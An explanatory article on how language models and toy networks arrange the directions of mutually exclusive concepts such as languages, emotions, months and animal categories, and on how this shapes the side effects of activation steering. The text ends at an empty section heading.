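# How neural networks represent mutually exclusive concepts, and what this means for activation steering

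## Mutually exclusive concepts and activation steering

Activation steering changes what a neural network does while it runs, without retraining it, by adding a vector to its internal state. The vector shifts the output toward some concept or behaviour. Suppose a multilingual language model is answering in English, and an experimenter adds a vector for French. If the method works, French words become more likely and English words less likely, since few words belong to both languages. The effect on Spanish and German is harder to predict. Both may become less likely, as English does. But Spanish resembles French, so a vector for French may include some features the two share, which could make Spanish more likely.

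A set of alternatives is a group of concepts of which at most one can hold at a time, such as the languages a word may be in. When an experimenter steers a model toward French, the other languages in the set are French's siblings. Safety research also deals with sets of alternatives, since a statement is true or false, and a reply complies with a request or refuses it. Anyone who steers a model toward honesty, or away from harmful compliance, needs to know which other behaviour will increase or decrease as a result.

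Language is convenient to test because a program can identify the language of the output. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) reports experiments steering two small open models between English and Chinese and between English and Spanish. Without steering, one of them, Qwen 3.5-2B, answered English prompts with no Chinese characters. When it was steered toward Chinese about two-thirds of the way through the network, 95% of the characters were Chinese. The effect depended on the direction used. In a stronger test, the Chinese direction produced 99% Chinese characters, while random directions of equal size produced 3%. Srivastav counted only the two languages in each pair, so the experiment doesn't show how steering affected other languages.

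Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) studied 21 languages in *Language Arithmetics*. They switched off the neurons most specific to English in Llama-3.1-8B and then asked it questions in English. In a few cases the model answered in Spanish, French or Russian. When they also switched off the French neurons, the answers moved mainly to Russian, with some in Italian, Spanish and Arabic. Some answers stayed in English in both cases. Suppressing one language evidently leaves the model's existing biases to determine which other language it uses.

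### Kinds of exclusivity

An animal cannot be both a mammal and a bird, but it can be neither, like a trout. Logicians call such concepts contraries. "Bird" and "not a bird" are contradictories, because exactly one of them is true of any animal. A set of concepts is exhaustive if at least one of them must apply, which often depends on context. "Mammal" and "bird" are exhaustive in a zoo house that keeps only warm-blooded animals. "True" and "false" are exhaustive for statements only if "neither" is ruled out.

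Making one of two contradictories less likely makes the other more likely, but this isn't always true of contraries. For example, a model steered away from mammals may write about birds, fish or the weather.

Joy and sadness come in degrees, and a wedding speech can express both. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and computed which words each vector directly favours or disfavours. The vector for "sad" favours "grief" and "tears" and disfavours "excited", as one would expect. But the five word fragments that the vector for "happy" disfavours most include "anger" and "angry", and none relate to sadness. So the words that an emotion's vector disfavours most need not be words for its familiar opposite.

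When a concept comes in degrees, the length of a steering vector also has a natural meaning, since a longer step along a sadness direction can represent more sadness. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, cautions that length may mean something else for categories without an order, such as languages or animals. For example, it is hard to say what would make one word twice as French as another.

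"Honest" and "dishonest" are mutually exclusive, but they don't cover everything a model can do, even though much work on steering treats them as two ends of a line. Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The answer is dishonest if the network encodes the right answer, Canberra, and outputs the wrong one anyway. If the network has the fact wrong, the answer is an error. The model might also hedge ("possibly Canberra") or decline to answer. Defining "dishonest" as everything that is not honest would make the pair exhaustive, but it would also count errors and refusals as lies. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi et al., 2025) describes the usual method, in which researchers instruct a model to be honest in some prompts and to lie in others, then take the difference between its internal states.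 Those prompts cover only two of the possible behaviours, so further experiments are needed to find out how steering along the resulting vector affects errors, hedges and refusals.

### Activations, logits and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which revises it, partly with information from other tokens. The activation is the vector at a given layer and token. In Srivastav's Qwen model it has 2,048 numbers, and there are 24 layers. After the last layer the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

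p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum over all tokens j in the vocabulary.

The next-token probabilities add up to 1, so raising one token's logit while the others stay fixed lowers the probability of every other token. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) expresses each logit as the inner product (the sum of the entry-by-entry products) of the final activation and that token's vector. Adding a steering vector to the final activation therefore raises the logits of tokens whose vectors have a positive inner product with it. The model generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A French word makes the next word more likely to be French, which helps keep the whole reply in one language.

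Researchers mostly compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is the inner product divided by the product of the two lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.97 between one model's vectors for "happy" and "joyful", and −0.83 between its vectors for "optimistic" and "upset".

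A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations. The linear probe in *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, takes the inner product of the activation with a learned direction and converts it into a probability that the concept is present. Two such probes, one for "mammal" and one for "bird", can both return 0.9. In *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) instead train one probe for all their languages, with a final softmax that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This suits their goal of locating each language's region of activation space, but it means that a high probability for one language forces low probabilities for the others, whether or not the network itself represents the languages as mutually exclusive. Testing for exclusivity inside the network requires separate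 probes or an intervention.

### Concepts as directions

Steering with a vector relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples. For instance, several language models arrange the days of the week, which are mutually exclusive, in a circle. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify a single model, layer, feature and dataset.

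The choice of feature can matter a great deal. The survey describes work on a network trained on the board game Othello, where a stone is either black or white. Researchers first tried linear probes for black and white, which were only 62–75% accurate. Probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%, which suggests that the network did keep two exclusive options apart, but according to whose stone it was rather than its color.

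Lee and colleagues also note that a successful probe shows that a concept can be read from the activation, but not that later layers use it. Testing whether they do requires changing the activation and observing the output.

The same distinction makes it harder to predict the effects of steering from cosine similarity. Networks can store more concepts than they have dimensions (superposition), so some concepts' directions must overlap. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the vector that represents a concept from the vector that reads it, using "cat" and "happy" as its example. Suppose, for illustration, that a network represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If later layers read "cat" with the vector (1, −0.75), they get 1 from the "cat" vector and 0 from the "happy" vector, so adding "happy" doesn't change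 the "cat" reading. If they read "cat" with (1, 0) instead, adding "happy" raises the reading by 0.6, even though the cosine similarity between the two concepts is the same.

### Making and using a steering vector

The basic operation is one addition. For an activation h, a steering vector v and a strength α,

h′ = h + αv.

Michaelov and colleagues point out that most methods for steering a model's output language add a vector that does not depend on the activation h, so a sentence already in French gets the same push as one in English. The strength of the push needs tuning, because too small a push may not move the activation into the target language's region and too large a push can ruin the text. These regions can also differ in size. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) found that among English, Greek and Chinese, the region for English, the model's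 main training language, was the largest.

The commonest recipe for v is the difference of means. One runs the model on texts that have the concept and on texts that lack it, averages the activations of each group, and subtracts:

v = mean(with the concept) − mean(without the concept).

What the vector represents depends on the second group. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) pairs German prompts with their English counterparts and subtracts the English mean from the German one. This gives a contrast vector, the difference between two alternatives. Wu and colleagues use the model's ordinary responses to assorted instructions as their second group, which gives a single-concept vector, the difference between one alternative and text in general.

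Birds and mammals bring out the difference. Write the mean activation for bird texts as a + b and for mammal texts as a + m, where a is the shared component, roughly "animal", and let g be the mean for text in general. Then

contrast vector: (a + b) − (a + m) = b − m

single-concept vector: (a + b) − g.

The shared component cancels in the contrast vector, which is designed to push against "mammal". The single-concept vector keeps the shared component, except for any part that g also contains. Adding the single-concept vector therefore makes the text more about animals as well as birds, and may also strengthen "mammal".

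*Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) uses a third method for eleven languages, subtracting from each language's mean the average of the other ten. This equals 11/10 times the difference between the language's mean and the average of all eleven, so it is the same kind of centring that Sofroniew and colleagues apply to emotions. Centred vectors add up to zero, so they cannot all be at right angles to one another, and with only two alternatives they are exact opposites. Some of the negative cosine similarity among such vectors therefore comes from the subtraction and is not by itself evidence that the network represents the concepts as opposites.

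A negative α subtracts the vector. Subtracting a contrast vector pushes activations toward the other alternative, while subtracting a single-concept vector pushes them away from the concept but not toward any particular alternative. Steering toward opposite ends of an axis can also have different effects. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) moved activations along an axis between joy and anger, and three raters who did not know the condition agreed that the tone shifted as intended. The text stayed fluent when steered toward joy but became garbled profanity when steered toward anger.

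Ablation removes a direction instead of adding one. Srivastav's version, with d a direction of length 1 and μ the average activation over a reference set of texts, is

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d.

This ablation removes h's deviation from the average along d and leaves the components orthogonal to d unchanged. Here the reference set was half English and half Chinese, so ablation put the activation about midway between the two languages. On Chinese prompts, ablating in the Qwen model's last layer cut the share of Chinese characters in the output from 89% to 18%, and the output shifted strongly toward English. Srivastav infers that the model has a built-in default to English. Interventions in the last layer can easily disrupt the output, and steering there often produced only repetition, but a second model showed a similar drop, from 93% to 26%.

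### Where exclusivity could come from

A network could separate mutually exclusive concepts through the arrangement of their directions, through components that suppress one concept when another is active, or through competition at the output. These mechanisms can operate together, but we would expect steering to have different side effects under each.

If the directions for French and Spanish point partly away from each other, steering toward French also steers away from Spanish. A probe for Spanish should register a drop in the same layer where the experimenter adds the vector. The drop should grow in proportion to α and become a rise when α is negative. Languages whose directions overlap with French should rise along with it. Closely related languages do seem hard to separate. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues, 2025) measured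 how often an intervention favoured an answer in the target language over the same answer in the source language. The figure was at or near 100% from Indonesian to most other languages, but mostly stayed around 50%, or chance, between Indonesian and Malay.

A suppressor would be a part of the network that responds to French and adds a vector opposite to the Spanish direction. The French and Spanish directions could then be orthogonal, and activation along the Spanish direction would fall only in later layers. The effect might begin only above some threshold, or French might suppress Spanish but not the reverse. Ablating the suppressor should remove the effect.

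Competition at the output requires neither. Raising the scores of French tokens lowers the probability of Spanish and unrelated tokens through the softmax, even if the network's internal evidence for Spanish has not changed. Lowering the French scores shifts probability back to tokens that already scored well. The fallback from English to Spanish, French and Russian in Gurgurov and colleagues' experiment looks like this, although turning off English could also produce the same pattern by turning off a mechanism that suppresses the other languages.

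None of these necessarily suppresses the competing concept completely. When Gurgurov and colleagues activated the neurons of a target language in Llama-3.1-8B, the model answered in that language 43% of the time at the best setting. When they also switched off the neurons of the source language, it did so 55% of the time. Switching those neurons off would not have helped if activating the target language had already fully suppressed the source language.

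The angle between two steering vectors is also not enough to predict how steering one behaviour will change another. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured these cross-effects for 67 behaviours in three models. They found that the effects often differ depending on which of the two behaviours one steers, whereas the angle is the same either way.

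## How training data shape the directions of rival concepts

Training determines whether a network's directions for French and Spanish point away from each other. It adjusts the network's weights, and with them these directions, to reduce errors on data in which some concepts occur together and others never do. This process is clearest in very small networks, where the experimenter chooses the concepts and how often they occur together.

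### Two features in one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. The input x lists the values of several features, each 0 if the feature is absent and between 0 and 1 if it is present. A matrix W compresses this list into an activation h with fewer entries, and the transpose of W expands it again:

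h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and b is a list of learned constants called biases. Each column of W is the direction of one feature. WᵀW contains the inner products of these directions, which determine how much one feature's presence changes the reading of another. Researchers call this change interference.

Two features can share a single dimension if W = [1, −1] and b = 0. Then h is the first feature minus the second.

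| Features present | h | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Second only | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Both | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

When only one of the two features is present, the network recovers it exactly, because the ReLU changes the other feature's output from −1 to 0. The features cancel if both are present, so the output is the same as for an empty input.

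Suppose the second feature is active, so h = −1, and an experimenter steers toward the first. Adding less than 1 only weakens the second feature. Adding exactly 1 gives h = 0, and the output contains neither feature. The first feature appears when more than 1 is added, and adding 2 gives h = 1. If neither feature had been active at the start, adding 1 would have been enough to reach h = 1.

Opposite directions work well for features that rarely occur together. Suppose each feature has the value 1 with probability p, independently of the other. The network above makes an error only when both are present, so its expected squared error is 2p². With W = [1, 0], it would store the first feature perfectly and lose the second, so its expected squared error would be p. Opposite directions are therefore better whenever p is below 1/2. If the two features never occur together, opposite directions give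 zero error however common each feature is.

This works only because of the ReLU. When feature i is the only one present, with value 1, the error in reading feature j is ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)². With a bias of zero, a negative inner product adds no error, while a positive one produces a false reading of j. A negative bias can remove small false readings, but it also shrinks the true ones. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ReLU and linear decoders for a pair of features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers almost all of their variance, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

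### Which features end up opposite

Elhage's group also varied which features occurred together, using networks with two hidden dimensions. When the two features in a pair never occurred together, training placed them in opposite directions. When they always occurred together, training placed them at right angles, so that neither interfered with reading the other. With three such pairs, there was no room for right angles, and the members of each pair lay side by side. When the features were also frequent, the two directions merged, so the network stored the sum of the pair but lost the difference between them.

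Three or more alternatives cannot all be exact opposites. Elhage and colleagues point out that the mildest form of superposition, in which n features lose just one dimension, arranges them as a regular simplex. Three features form an equilateral triangle and four a tetrahedron. The cosine similarity between any two corners follows from the fact that the n unit vectors add up to zero. If c is the inner product of each pair, the squared length of the sum is

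n + n(n − 1)c = 0, so c = −1/(n − 1).

This is −1 for two alternatives, −1/2 for three and −0.05 for 21, the number of languages in the experiment by Gurgurov and colleagues. So in a large set, a step toward one corner barely moves the activation away from any one of the others.

When dimensions are scarce, the directions of some siblings must partly align, because at most m + 1 directions in an m-dimensional space can all have negative inner products with one another. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, trained an autoencoder of the same kind to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20. Independently in each group, one randomly chosen feature was present 75% of the time, and none was present otherwise. After training, features in different groups were at right angles, while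 features in the same group overlapped. Each group occupied five dimensions, so at most six of its 20 directions could all oppose one another. Steering toward at least some features must therefore raise the readings of some siblings before the bias and ReLU, even though all the features in a group exclude one another equally in the data.

Huang and Hahn argue that mutual exclusivity may be a more fundamental condition for superposition than rarity. Their experiment supports this, since every feature was present in 3.75% of inputs, yet only mutually exclusive features overlapped. They expect language models to have many groups of mutually exclusive features. For example, the subject of a sentence cannot be both "Alice" and "Bob". If each group has its own subspace, steering within one should affect the other concepts in that group but not unrelated ones.

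Rare features can still have overlapping directions even when they aren't mutually exclusive. Elhage's group trained a network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon, in which adjacent directions have a positive inner product. The group cautions that such regular shapes may be partly specific to toy models.

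### Words that occur together

Words in real text co-occur in much richer patterns than a few exclusive groups. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) replaced the artificial features with the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing common function words. Each input recorded only which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The autoencoder had the same form as before, with about 1.62 million inputs for training and 180,000 for validation.

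In this setting, interference often improved reconstruction. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together, and their directions have a positive inner product, so "December" raises the network's output for "Christmas". When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, its output was about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the validation samples that contained "Christmas", the other words made its output more accurate. "Beatles" depended even more on context. The network could hardly reconstruct the word alone, but captured over half of its variance in real passages. A negative bias kept the words out of the output when related words occurred without them.

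Related words also formed clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were distinct with 200 hidden dimensions and weaker with 800, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Prieto and colleagues explain this by the total squared length of the directions. If each of 10,000 words is stored with a direction of length 1, that total is about 10,000. Projecting all the words onto 200 shared dimensions reduces it to 200, but loses whatever those dimensions do not capture.

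January appears with February and December more often than with August, and in a network with 1,000 hidden dimensions, the directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order. If the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle, the cosine similarity is 0.87 for adjacent months, 0 for months three apart and −1 for months six apart. Moving an activation toward June in that plane therefore also moves it toward May and July, and moves it away from December more than from any other month. The same experiment on OpenWebText, a broader collection of web pages, produced a circle for the days of the week.

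The number of hidden dimensions also affects how a network arranges features. In a simpler test, Prieto's group trained autoencoders on twelve artificial features with a circular pattern of co-occurrence. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten they formed opposite pairs, and with twelve they were at right angles. Two adjacent features could therefore have a positive inner product in a narrow network and an inner product of zero in a wide one, even with the same data structure.

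January and February exclude each other only as answers to a question such as "In which month did this happen?" A paragraph in the training data can mention both.

### Circles and hierarchies without direct co-occurrence

Words that never appear together can still have similar directions. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed vector based on how often it appears near other words. They proved that the vectors for the months form a circle if how often two months appear together, adjusted for how common each is, depends only on the time between them. Then they deleted every month–month entry from the co-occurrence statistics of English Wikipedia and computed the embeddings again. The months, excluding May, which the analysis left out, still formed a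 circle in calendar order.

The missing information could be recovered from how often each month appears with other words. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" appears more often with "August". A handful of seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough. Karkada and colleagues therefore attribute the circle to the vocabulary as a whole. This means that removing every text in which two alternatives appear together need not push their directions apart, as long as they still appear in similar contexts.

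Co-occurrence can also explain how models represent hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used WordNet, a database that links each concept to more general ones, such as "bird" to "animal" and "animal" to "organism". They found that the average co-occurrence of two words falls roughly exponentially with their distance in the resulting tree. From this they derived the main axes along which the word vectors should vary. The first should mostly reflect depth in the tree, the second should separate plants from animals, and later ones should separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Embeddings trained on co-occurrence matched the prediction well above chance, and so did the vectors that the language model Gemma 2B uses to compute its logits.

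In the curve that Nava and Wyart fitted for organisms, the inner product of two words' vectors is proportional to exp(−1.235d), where d is the number of links between the words in the tree. "Bird" and "fish" are two links apart, which gives a cosine similarity of about 0.08, compared with less than 0.01 for "bird" and "tree". Siblings therefore have slightly similar directions in this idealized model. Subtracting the average of the two sibling vectors from each, as in the centred vectors described earlier, would make them exact opposites, but adding the original vector for "bird" would not reduce an activation's component along "fish".

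A circle can also arise without any such correlations if a task requires the network to compute with a quantity. Prieto's group calls a feature presence-coding if it records whether something, such as the word "cat", is there and a linear classifier can detect it. A value-coding feature records a number, such as an angle or a latitude, that a linear probe can read off. The arrangement of presence-coding features depends on the correlations in the data and on how scarce dimensions are, while that of value-coding features follows from the numbers they record.

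To test the second case, the researchers trained a network to give the compass direction between pairs of the 1,000 most populous US cities. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities' vectors still predicted the map coordinates of the others, explaining 98% of the variance. Keeping only the coordinate directions reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%.

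The months and days in a language model may combine both kinds. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. They showed, by intervening on the activations, that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as counting forward from a given day. They contrast this with a concept like dog breed, which might have a corner of a simplex for each breed, in no particular order.

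Steering has different effects when concepts lie on a circle than when they form the corners of a simplex. Suppose a model computes the month from the angle of the activation on a circle, with January at 0° and April at 90°. Adding an equally long April vector to a January activation gives an angle of 45°, which would favour February and March over both January and April. On a simplex, adding one corner to another gives a point equally close to both and no closer to any other corner than before.

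### Labels that exclude each other

A classifier's labels are mutually exclusive by design, since each training image has one correct answer. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that, late in training, the last-layer activations for examples of the same class converge to a single point. The class means, measured from their overall average, become equally long and equally far apart, with a cosine similarity of −1/(C − 1) between any two of the C classes. The vectors that compute the logits line up with these means. The means again form a regular simplex, here because the training loss treats every wrong label alike, so cars end up no nearer to trucks than to dogs.

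The simplex requires C classes of equal size and at least C − 1 dimensions. A language model has many more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions, so the whole vocabulary cannot form a simplex. A small set of concepts, such as a few animal categories, can, and researchers have measured such simplices in language models.

Language models give similar contexts similar activations, which seems to conflict with this theory. A long passage rarely appears twice in the training data, so nearly every long context has a single correct next word. Neural collapse would then predict that contexts with different next words are equally far apart, whatever they mean. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, looked for an explanation by training transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on three artificial languages.

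In the simplest language studied, each input combined an arbitrary ID with a shade of a color and a variety of a shape. The label was one of eight combinations, such as "red circle". As labels, "red circle" and "red square" are no more alike than "red circle" and "blue star". Yet early in training, around the 30th pass through the data, the activations grouped by shared color and shape. By the 10,000th pass, this grouping had weakened and the activations had moved toward the equal separation of a simplex. The largest models had the clearest early grouping and also came closest to the simplex, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the grouping.

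The other two languages, which had simple grammars, produced a similar sequence, but more of the grouping remained at the end. In the language with nested phrases, the narrowest models kept the most grouping. Zhao and colleagues note that language models usually don't train on the same data many times, and that it is unclear how the result applies to training on fresh text. If language models stop training in something like the early phase, similarity of meaning should still influence the angles between siblings.

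### Opposing pressures on the same words

Training on next-token prediction pulls the vectors of two rival words together in contexts that suit both, and pushes them apart in contexts that suit only one. After "She fed the", the next word may be "cat" or "dog", but not both. When the text continues with "cat", training raises the logit of "cat" and lowers every other logit in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. The logit of "dog" therefore falls more than that of "carburetor", because "dog" was more plausible. When a similar context continues with "dog", training raises the logit of "dog" and lowers that of "cat". If the two words are equally common in such contexts, their logits end up equally high there, which pulls their vectors together. A sentence about barking suits only "dog", so training on it pushes the vectors apart.

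The earlier example of birds and mammals can express this balance. Suppose their shared component a has length t, while the distinguishing components b and m are opposite vectors of length s, at right angles to a. The cosine similarity between a + b and a + m is then

(t² − s²) / (t² + s²).

The cosine is 0.6 when t = 2 and s = 1, −0.6 when t = 1 and s = 2, and 0 when the two lengths are equal. Two siblings at a right angle can therefore have a large shared component and an equally large opposing one. A contrast vector would isolate the opposing component by cancelling the shared one.

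Image classifiers can represent similar classes as close together even when the labels are mutually exclusive. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained vision transformers on ten classes of image, with a narrow layer just before the output. "Cat" lay closer to "dog" than to less similar classes. The average absolute cosine similarity between classes was 0.61 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.12 when it had ten, close to the 0.11 of a regular simplex, in which all classes are equally far apart. An average near 0.11 doesn't show that the classes were equally far apart, however. The pattern of similarities still had a correlation of 0.80 between networks trained from different random starting weights, which suggests that the images continued to influence it.

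Chance has more influence on the directions of two concepts when the training data do not link them. In an experiment with seven artificial classes in two dimensions, Stevinson and colleagues found that uncorrelated features settled at different angles in each training run, whereas features with strong correlations across the whole set settled into nearly the same arrangement every time. A steering side effect caused by an accidental overlap between directions may therefore be absent in another model trained on the same data. Side effects that come from shared contexts are more likely to recur.

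## How language models encode a set of categories

The experiments in the previous section measured the arrangement of concepts that training produced. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) instead specifies what a steering vector for a concept should change and what it should leave alone, then derives how the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "mammal" must be arranged. The theory covers only the last layer of a language model, where the activation and the token vectors determine the logits.

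### A fixed way to measure angles

The angle between two token vectors is partly arbitrary. If two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the final activation is (p, q), their logits are p and q. If the token vectors are instead (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the activation is (p, q − p), the logits are the same, but the angle between the token vectors is 45° instead of 90°. In general, multiplying every token vector by an invertible matrix A doesn't change the logits if the activation is multiplied by the inverse of A's transpose. Subtracting the same vector from every token vector shifts all the logits equally, so it doesn't change the output probabilities either.

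Park and colleagues therefore look for coordinates in which angles have a meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if one can change either of them freely without changing the other. For example, language and sex are separable, since "king" has the counterparts "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product is an inner product under which separable concepts are at right angles. The researchers estimate it by whitening the token vectors:

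g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean(γ))

Here γ(y) is the original vector of token y, and the mean and covariance are computed over the whole vocabulary. After whitening, the token vectors vary equally in every direction. The matching inverse transformation is applied to the activation, so the model's output stays the same. Cosine similarities after whitening can differ greatly from those of the raw vectors.

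### Why a concept's vector has a length

In this theory, a vector represents a concept if adding any positive multiple of it makes the concept more likely without affecting separable or subordinate concepts. A subordinate concept is a distinction within the original one, such as "dog or cat" within "animal". Adding the "animal" vector should therefore not change the text's language, which is a separable concept, or favour "dog" over "cat".

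The condition on "dog" and "cat" determines how the vector relates to each word. Adding αv to the activation changes the difference between their logits by

α v · (g(dog) − g(cat)).

If the ratio of their probabilities is to stay the same, "dog" and "cat" must have the same inner product with the animal direction, v. The same argument applies to any two animal words, and to any two non-animal words, such as "sandwich" and "diamond". With a suitable choice of origin, every non-animal word has an inner product of 0 with v, and every animal word has the same positive inner product, b.

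Any positive multiple of the vector for "animal" would meet the definition so far, so the concept has a direction but no fixed length. Park and colleagues set the length to b, the value that animal words share when projected onto that direction. They don't expect the projections to match exactly in a trained model. Those of animal words should scatter around b and those of other words around 0, with a spread that is small compared with b.

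Once the vectors have lengths, subtracting one from another makes sense. The vector for "bird" minus the vector for "mammal" is a contrast vector that meets the definition for the choice between the two.

### Parents, children and siblings

Park and colleagues represent a set of categories as a polytope, a shape with flat sides, whose corners are the categories' vectors. Any list of concepts can be represented this way, even unrelated ones like "dog", "sandwich" and "running". But they prove that the polytope is a simplex if the categories are mutually exclusive and the model can assign them any combination of probabilities. For example, the vectors for mammals, birds, fish and reptiles form a tetrahedron.

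If the vectors for three categories ended on a single line, moving along it could not make the third category more likely without changing the ratio between the probabilities of the other two. If the vectors end at the corners of a triangle, moving toward the third corner at right angles to the opposite side makes the third category more likely and keeps that ratio the same. The triangle's sides can differ in length, unlike those of the regular simplex in neural collapse.

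The vector for the parent category is perpendicular to the whole shape. Adding "animal" must not change the ratio of birds to mammals, so the "animal" vector must be perpendicular to the difference between the "bird" and "mammal" vectors. It is also perpendicular to the difference between the "bird" and "animal" vectors. The "bird" vector is therefore the "animal" vector plus a component perpendicular to it, as in the earlier example where a was the shared component and b and m distinguished birds from mammals.

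The vectors for sibling categories such as "bird" and "mammal" can form an acute, right or obtuse angle, so they need not be opposites. Their inner product is |a|² + b · m, and the theorems do not determine b · m. The definition allows any of these angles because "mammal" is neither separable from "bird" nor subordinate to it.

The theory does predict how each word's logit should change. Suppose, for illustration, that the squared length of the "animal" vector is 4 and those of the "bird" and "mammal" vectors are 9. If the theory held exactly, adding a vector once would change the logits as follows:

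| Vector added | "eagle" | "dog" | "trout" | "sandwich" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | +4 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| bird | +9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bird − animal | +5 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| bird − mammal | +9 | −9 | 0 | 0 |

The "bird" vector contains the "animal" vector, which raises the logit of "dog" by 4, and a distinguishing component, which lowers it by 4. The two effects cancel, so the logit of "dog" changes no more than that of "sandwich", and the softmax reduces the probabilities of both words in the same proportion. An ideal single-concept vector would therefore suppress sibling concepts only as much as it suppresses unrelated words. The contrast vector directly lowers the logits of mammals but does not change those of fish.

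### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested their predictions on Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and uses vectors with 2,048 dimensions. They took concepts from WordNet and counted each word as a member of every category above it, so "dog" belongs to both "mammal" and "animal". They kept only concepts with at least 50 words, which left 593 noun and 364 verb concepts. They also tested nouns on LLaMA-3-8B, with largely similar results.

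For each concept, the researchers used 70% of its words to find a direction along which those words had similar values and stood apart from the rest of the vocabulary. They then projected the remaining words onto the resulting vector and divided by its length. The theory predicts a value of 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out words averaged close to 1, and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the token vectors among the words, the held-out words fell to about 0, so the result depends on what the words mean.

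However, a random word is rarely a sibling, so the test gives little information about whether mammals have a value of 0 on the "bird" vector, as the table above assumes. Sibling concepts in Gemma-2B had similar vectors, and the similarity disappeared after shuffling.

The researchers also calculated how much adding a contrast vector of length 1 changes the difference between two words' logits. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of this change across pairs of words.

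| Contrast vector added | Change for that contrast | Subordinate contrast | Change for the subordinate contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The subordinate contrasts hardly changed on average, but individual pairs did. A change of 1.22, one standard deviation for mammals and reptiles, multiplies the ratio of two words' probabilities by 3.4. These figures also come from the same words the researchers used to estimate the vectors, so they probably look somewhat better than they would on new words.

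Two words' probabilities can change even when the difference between their logits doesn't, as Park, Nief and colleagues point out in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026). If a vector raises the logits of "king" and "King" equally, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same, but both words gain probability at the expense of the rest of the vocabulary. In one example, they steered Gemma-3-4B from plain verbs such as "maintain" toward third-person forms such as "maintains". Partway through, a large share of the probability went to unrelated tokens such as "to".

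### Feelings and nonsense

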